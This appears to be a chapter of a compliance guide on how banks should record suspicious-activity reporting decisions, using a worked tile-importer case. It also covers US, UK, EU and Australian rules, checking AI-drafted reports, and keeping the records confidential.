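A year after the officer reported the tile importer, an examiner may ask whether she had good reason to report it. By then the missing order may have turned up, the bank may have updated its software, and the officer may have left her job. If the file holds only the report and her signature, the examiner may learn whether she was right, but not whether her decision was sensible given what she knew at the time.

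### What the record should contain

The template below follows the five steps of the review. The case system fills in most of it, and the officer has written much of the rest by the time she decides.

| Field | Contents | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Customer, alert and case numbers; earlier cases and reports | System |
| Evidence held | Every document the bank had that day, with a saved copy, and which ones the officer opened | System |
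| Evidence missing | Documents the bank asked for and did not get | Investigator |
| Software | Version, cut-off, score, recommendation and reasons as displayed; the unedited draft and the prompt that produced it | System |
| View before advice | Decision, confidence, and what would change her mind | Officer |
| View after advice | Whether it changed, and which fact changed it | Officer |
| Alternative rejected | The best case for the opposite decision, and the fact that counts against it | Officer |
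| Decision and reasons | The outcome, explained from the facts of this case | Officer |
| Changes to the draft | What she added, removed or corrected | System |
| People and times | Who investigated, decided and submitted, on what authority, and when each step happened | System |
| Later additions | Anything learned afterwards, dated and kept separate | Whoever adds it |

The bank needs to record the model version because an update can give the same payments a different score. Running the new model on those payments would not show an examiner what the compliance officer saw. Staff also keep adding to the customer's file, so the bank has to preserve the file as it stood on the day of the decision, not just link to it.

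The recorded times can count against the officer. UK banks must report as soon as practicable once they suspect. Australian banks have three business days, or 24 hours if the suspicion concerns terrorist financing, according to *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), a guide from AUSTRAC, Australia's FIU. If the officer records "I suspect the last two transfers, 70%" on a Monday and the bank files the report the following week, her own entry proves the delay. That may tempt her to write vaguer entries. The bank can remove most of that temptation by keeping the queue short.

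### Two records of the tile importer's case

Both of these records end in a report to the FIU.

| Field | Record that repeats the recommendation | Record that shows judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Full review of account and customer file completed." | "Read account history, customer file, pro forma invoice of 2 March and director's answer of 26 March. No order or invoice for the last two transfers." |
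| Software | "System recommended escalation." | "Version 4.2, score 0.71, 'escalate': round sums, new payee, break with past behaviour. The model does not use invoices." |
| View before advice | "Suspicious." | "First three transfers match the invoice. I suspect the last two, 70%. An order for the other £40,000 would change my mind." |
| View after advice | "Agree with system." | "Unchanged. The draft calls all five transfers unexplained, but the invoice covers three." |
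| Alternative rejected | "No plausible explanation identified." | "The man may have lent the firm money for a second order. Asked about it, the director said 'more stock' and did not mention a lender." |
| Reasons | "Activity inconsistent with customer profile and indicative of money laundering." | "£20,000 came from a man with no known link to the firm the day before each of the last two transfers. He may be using a genuine importer to send his own money abroad." |
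| Changes to draft | "None." | "Cut the suspicious total from £100,000 to £40,000. Added the invoice. Deleted 'unexplained'." |
| Decision | "Report. Signing officer, 31 March." | "Report last two transfers. A. Reid, signing officer, 31 March. Opened 10:01, view saved 10:07, decided 10:13." |

An examiner can open each item that Reid lists on the evidence line, but nobody could check an entry that read only "full review". Reid's software entry would let the bank find this case again if version 4.2 proved faulty. Reid also notes there a limit of the model that mattered in this case.

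The word "suspicious" could refer to one transfer or all five. Reid separates them and names a document that would prove her wrong. After seeing the advice, both officers agree that the case merits a report, but only Reid notices the mistake in the draft.

The first record is plainly false only in its line about alternatives, because the invoice in the file explains three of the transfers. The reasons that follow could apply to the café or almost any other customer. The first officer also left the draft unchanged and so sent the FIU a total that was £60,000 too high. The last line gives no name or times, so the examiner can't tell who decided or whether the decision took 12 minutes or 50 seconds.

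An examiner can test any record by asking whether its sentences would fit another customer's file. Every line of the first record would.

### What the rules require

| | US | UK | EU, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a report | Keep the report and supporting documents for five years from filing | Save a copy, which a supervisor may request | Keep the report and a record of the assessment |
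| After a decision not to report | No record required | The reporting offences require no record | Keep a record of the assessment |

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four US banking regulators confirmed, in answers to banks' questions, that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a SAR. If it does document the decision, "a short, concise statement" will probably be enough in most cases, though a complex investigation may justify more. FinCEN had encouraged such records since 2006 without requiring them, and the new answers did not change the law. Some lawyers still advise banks to keep the records. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* calls this "a prudent practice".

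In the UK, an officer who closes a case may later have to show that she had no reasonable grounds for suspicion, or that she had a reasonable excuse. A note written that day is much better evidence than her memory. When someone submits a suspicious activity report, the National Crime Agency tells them, in its *UKFIU SARs Best Practice Guidance* (2025), to explain why they are suspicious and how they became so.

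The agency adds, in reference to court orders and police enquiries, that "suspicion should not be inherited". A bank that learns of police interest in a customer should review the customer and report only if it forms its own suspicion. The same reasoning applies well to a software recommendation, although the guidance doesn't extend it that far. The officer also has to save a copy of the report before submitting it, because she can't view, save or print it afterwards. If she makes a late change, she has to save it again.

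EU law will have the most demanding record-keeping requirements. *Article 77 Record retention* (2024) requires a bank to record the information and circumstances it considered in an assessment, and the result, "whether or not such assessment results in a suspicious transaction report". The bank may not redact these records. It may keep references instead of copies only if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it.

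The bank must keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends, and then delete the personal data unless another law requires the bank to keep it longer. Authorities can extend the period by up to five more years in individual cases. If a Dublin bank closes an alert in 2027 on a customer who leaves in 2040, it has to keep the record until 2045. The duty arguably covers automatic closures too, since they result from an assessment. A bank with Tarn Bank's figures would have about 103,000 automatic closures a year, so it would need software to create the records.

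The bank must also be able to find its records. The European Union's *Article 78 Provision of records to competent authorities* (2024) requires banks to have systems for answering the authorities' enquiries "fully and speedily".

### Whether to record decisions not to report

Three weeks before FinCEN published its answers, Hurley (2025), the US Treasury official responsible for the subject, criticized this paperwork in a speech, *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*: "Every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting ..." According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed decisions that a bank had not exhaustively justified. Banks responded by writing long defensive notes that did little for law enforcement.

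If the officer wrote up 100 rejected cases a month herself, two-minute notes would take her just over three hours instead of the 42 calculated earlier. That would leave her nearly four more minutes for each of her 600 cases.

The objection to closing an alert without recording the reason is that nobody can properly check the decision. The Dutch central bank criticised bunq partly because bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions and not similar ones. Unexplained closures also make poor training data, since a case closed because an invoice matched looks the same as one an analyst rushed to close at the end of the day.

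If a bank has preserved the evidence, it can count its wrong closures without the first officer's written reasons, which a blind re-reviewer should not read anyway. Supporters of less paperwork can use this as an argument, but the bank can't tell from the count whether the officer missed a document, misread it or never received it, and each of those problems needs a different remedy.

Hurley's own plan depends on checks of this kind. He wants examiners to judge banks by results, including how rarely they miss activity they should have caught. A bank can't estimate that without reviewing the cases it closed.

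Most of the work in recording a decision is writing the explanation, which can be very short. If the café owner had produced his documents, the officer could have written: "Closed. Refund agreement matches payer and £48,000; kitchen supplier's invoice matches £46,500." That note takes a minute to write and tells a checker which two documents to open. If the evidence were saved automatically, the record would probably satisfy both Article 77 and FinCEN.

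Spending even one minute on a note for each of the 8,600 alerts that the software recommends closing would take 143 hours a month. If the bank closes those alerts automatically, the system can save each one's data, score and model version, and the manager's signed decision on the cut-off can serve as the recorded reason for closing it.

In the UK, the victim's bank and the fraudster's bank have often both reported the same fraud. The National Crime Agency's *SARs in Action* (2026) describes a change under which the victim's bank may now choose not to report if it has notified the other bank, which knows more about the account that received the money. This reduces paperwork without hiding the reasons for anyone's decision.

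### What FIUs want from a report

AUSTRAC asks reporters to explain who was involved, what they did, where, when and how they did it, and why it is suspicious. Its guide includes examples of real types of good and bad reports. In one bad example, the reporter wrote only one sentence, stating that a client's deposits and withdrawals seemed inconsistent with his age. In another, a bank submitted a report after a police enquiry, even though its own review had found nothing suspicious and the customer had no active accounts or other products.

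In one of the good examples, a cryptocurrency exchange included evidence in the customer's favour. It reported forged identity documents and money moving rapidly through an account, but added that its analysis of the customer's transactions suggested low risk and that the customer might be a target of fraud. An officer can therefore mention the tile importer's invoice without weakening her report.

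British police also value quality over quantity, according to AAT Comment's *SARs Reporter Booklet highlights*, and a report that leads to no immediate action often becomes useful later, when someone links it with other intelligence. The officer has to get the facts right the first time, because UK reports, including any mistakes in them, generally stay on a searchable database for six years. The National Crime Agency wants a new report if fresh information adds to the suspicion, but not if the information reduces or removes it. If the importer's missing order turned up in April, the officer would not file a second report.

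### Official statements on AI-written reports

The most direct official warning came in late 2025 from Katie Miller, deputy chief executive of the Australian regulator AUSTRAC. She said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports, full of data but with little intelligence value, and warned that banks might be sending large numbers of reports simply to avoid penalties. According to industry sources cited in The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*, AUSTRAC had met several banks to urge more careful use of AI and had privately reprimanded one major bank, though the reprimand is second-hand information.

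AUSTRAC's guide and the British guidance, both from December 2025, don't cover AI drafting, so they neither forbid it nor require a bank to disclose it. In the US, Hurley said that a bank whose AI reduced false alerts and got vital information to law enforcement faster should be "celebrated, not written up". Hurley was praising better detection and set no standard for drafts.

AUSTRAC also uses language models to analyse the reports it receives, according to its *CEO speech AFIA Risk Summit*. A mistake in fluent text could therefore pass from a bank's model to the agency's without anyone noticing, which makes the check before submission more important.

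### Checking a machine-written draft

Three American lawyers, Rimon, Shabana and Seelig (2024), in *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*, supported using AI for first drafts. They expected staff to keep the decision on whether to file, at least for the time being, and stressed that a bank remains liable when it buys the tool from someone else. Tarn Bank could check each draft as follows:

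1. The screen shades all machine-written text. The shading disappears only when a person confirms or rewrites the sentence, and the system keeps the original.
2. The investigator opens the source of every factual statement. A link that the software supplies is only a place to start.
3. She marks opinions, which have no source, so that the officer can replace them with her own reasons.
4. She goes through the index of documents and asks what the draft has left out.
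5. The officer deletes any sentence that would fit another customer equally well.

For the tile importer, the check might produce this:

| Statement in the draft | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The customer sent five transfers of £20,000 in March." | Account history | Correct |
| "The customer had not paid this company before." | Six years of payments | Correct |
| "All five transfers are unexplained." | Pro forma invoice | Wrong for the first three |
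| "A third party funded the transfers." | Incoming payments | True only of the last two |
| "The activity is indicative of money laundering." | None | Opinion; give the officer's reason |

Checking a draft with 15 factual statements takes five minutes at 20 seconds per statement, but the officer has only two minutes to decide and correct the report. The investigator therefore checks every statement and signs to confirm that she has done so. The officer then rechecks the statements her decision depends on.

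They also have to check the rest of the form. The British form has separate fields for suspicious transactions, and the National Crime Agency wants only those that the reporter believes are connected with the laundering. If the software had entered all five transfers, correcting only the narrative would leave £60,000 of apparently genuine tile payments recorded as suspicious in the database.

A machine draft can also be too long. The British form allows 8,000 characters for the reasons, or roughly 1,300 words, and a language model can easily fill the space. The agency asks for a concise, chronological account in plain English and a summary of one or two sentences.

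The bank could add a sentence telling the FIU how it produced the text, such as "Software drafted this report, and an officer checked it against the account records." If several such reports contained the same mistake, the disclosure would help the FIU trace it to one product. But the sentence would soon become boilerplate if the software added it automatically, whether or not an officer had checked the report.

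### Reasons written after the decision

A language model can fill in every field of the template within seconds, including an alternative explanation and a reason for rejecting it. Suppose the officer signs the report on the tile importer after 50 seconds and then clicks a button marked "generate reasons". The generated record mentions the invoice, the unknown man and the director's answer. It could read just like Reid's, although the officer knew none of those facts when she signed.

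People did this before they had language models, as in U.S. Bank's rubber-stamped validation of its monitoring software.

Model-generated reasons are weak evidence of why an officer reported a case, because a model can usually defend either outcome. A quality reviewer can demonstrate this by asking the model to justify closing a case the officer reported. If that justification is equally convincing, the original text is no evidence of why the officer chose to report.

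The compliance officer's provisional view is better evidence because she commits to it before she sees the recommendation, and it can turn out to be wrong. The bank can compare it with the log of documents she opened. A reviewer can also ask her, without the file in front of her, what made her hesitate in a few recent cases. She will have forgotten some, so one blank answer proves little, but an officer who can't recall a single difficulty in ten cases probably didn't look for any.

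A determined officer could still commit fraud by pasting the evidence into another program and copying out its opinion as her own. Planting drafts with an important omission among the real ones makes cheating harder, though the other program might notice the omission too.

Software can turn the officer's rough notes into clear sentences, provided that the notes stay on file and it adds no reasons that aren't in them. If she remembers another reason the next day, she should add it as a separate entry with that day's date, because replacing the original would make the whole record less trustworthy.

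### Who may see the record

The record shows whether the bank sent a report, so the customer can't see it and most staff shouldn't. As described earlier, US banks may still discuss the facts behind the report with customers. The NCUA's *Joint Statement Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications* (2026) adds that they may do so even if a well-informed customer could guess from those facts that a report exists.

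Tarn Bank can therefore divide the record in two. The payments, the invoice and the director's answer go in the ordinary customer file, where a branch manager might read "no invoice received for the last two transfers". The recommendation, the officer's views, the decision and the report go in a restricted part. Every investigated case should have a restricted part, because if only reported customers had one, staff would soon work out what it meant.

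The split also helps the bank give customers the explanation they are entitled to when it closes their account. Whoever writes the explanation can work from the ordinary file, which contains no report to reveal by accident. In the EU, redaction is banned, so the bank has to control who opens the restricted part instead of blacking out passages.

Too much secrecy would prevent the checks described earlier. Second readers and quality reviewers need access to the restricted part, under the same duty of confidentiality as the officer. On the British reporting site, an officer can mark a draft as private, but then no colleague can view, edit or submit it. If she fell ill before finishing an urgent report, her deputy would have to start again.

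Outside suppliers are a further risk, because a prompt that asks a language model to draft a SAR on a named customer reveals that the bank is preparing one. Rimon and colleagues advise banks to keep control of their prompts as well as their data. Banks should know where the supplier stores both, who can read them, and whether the supplier uses them to train models for other clients.
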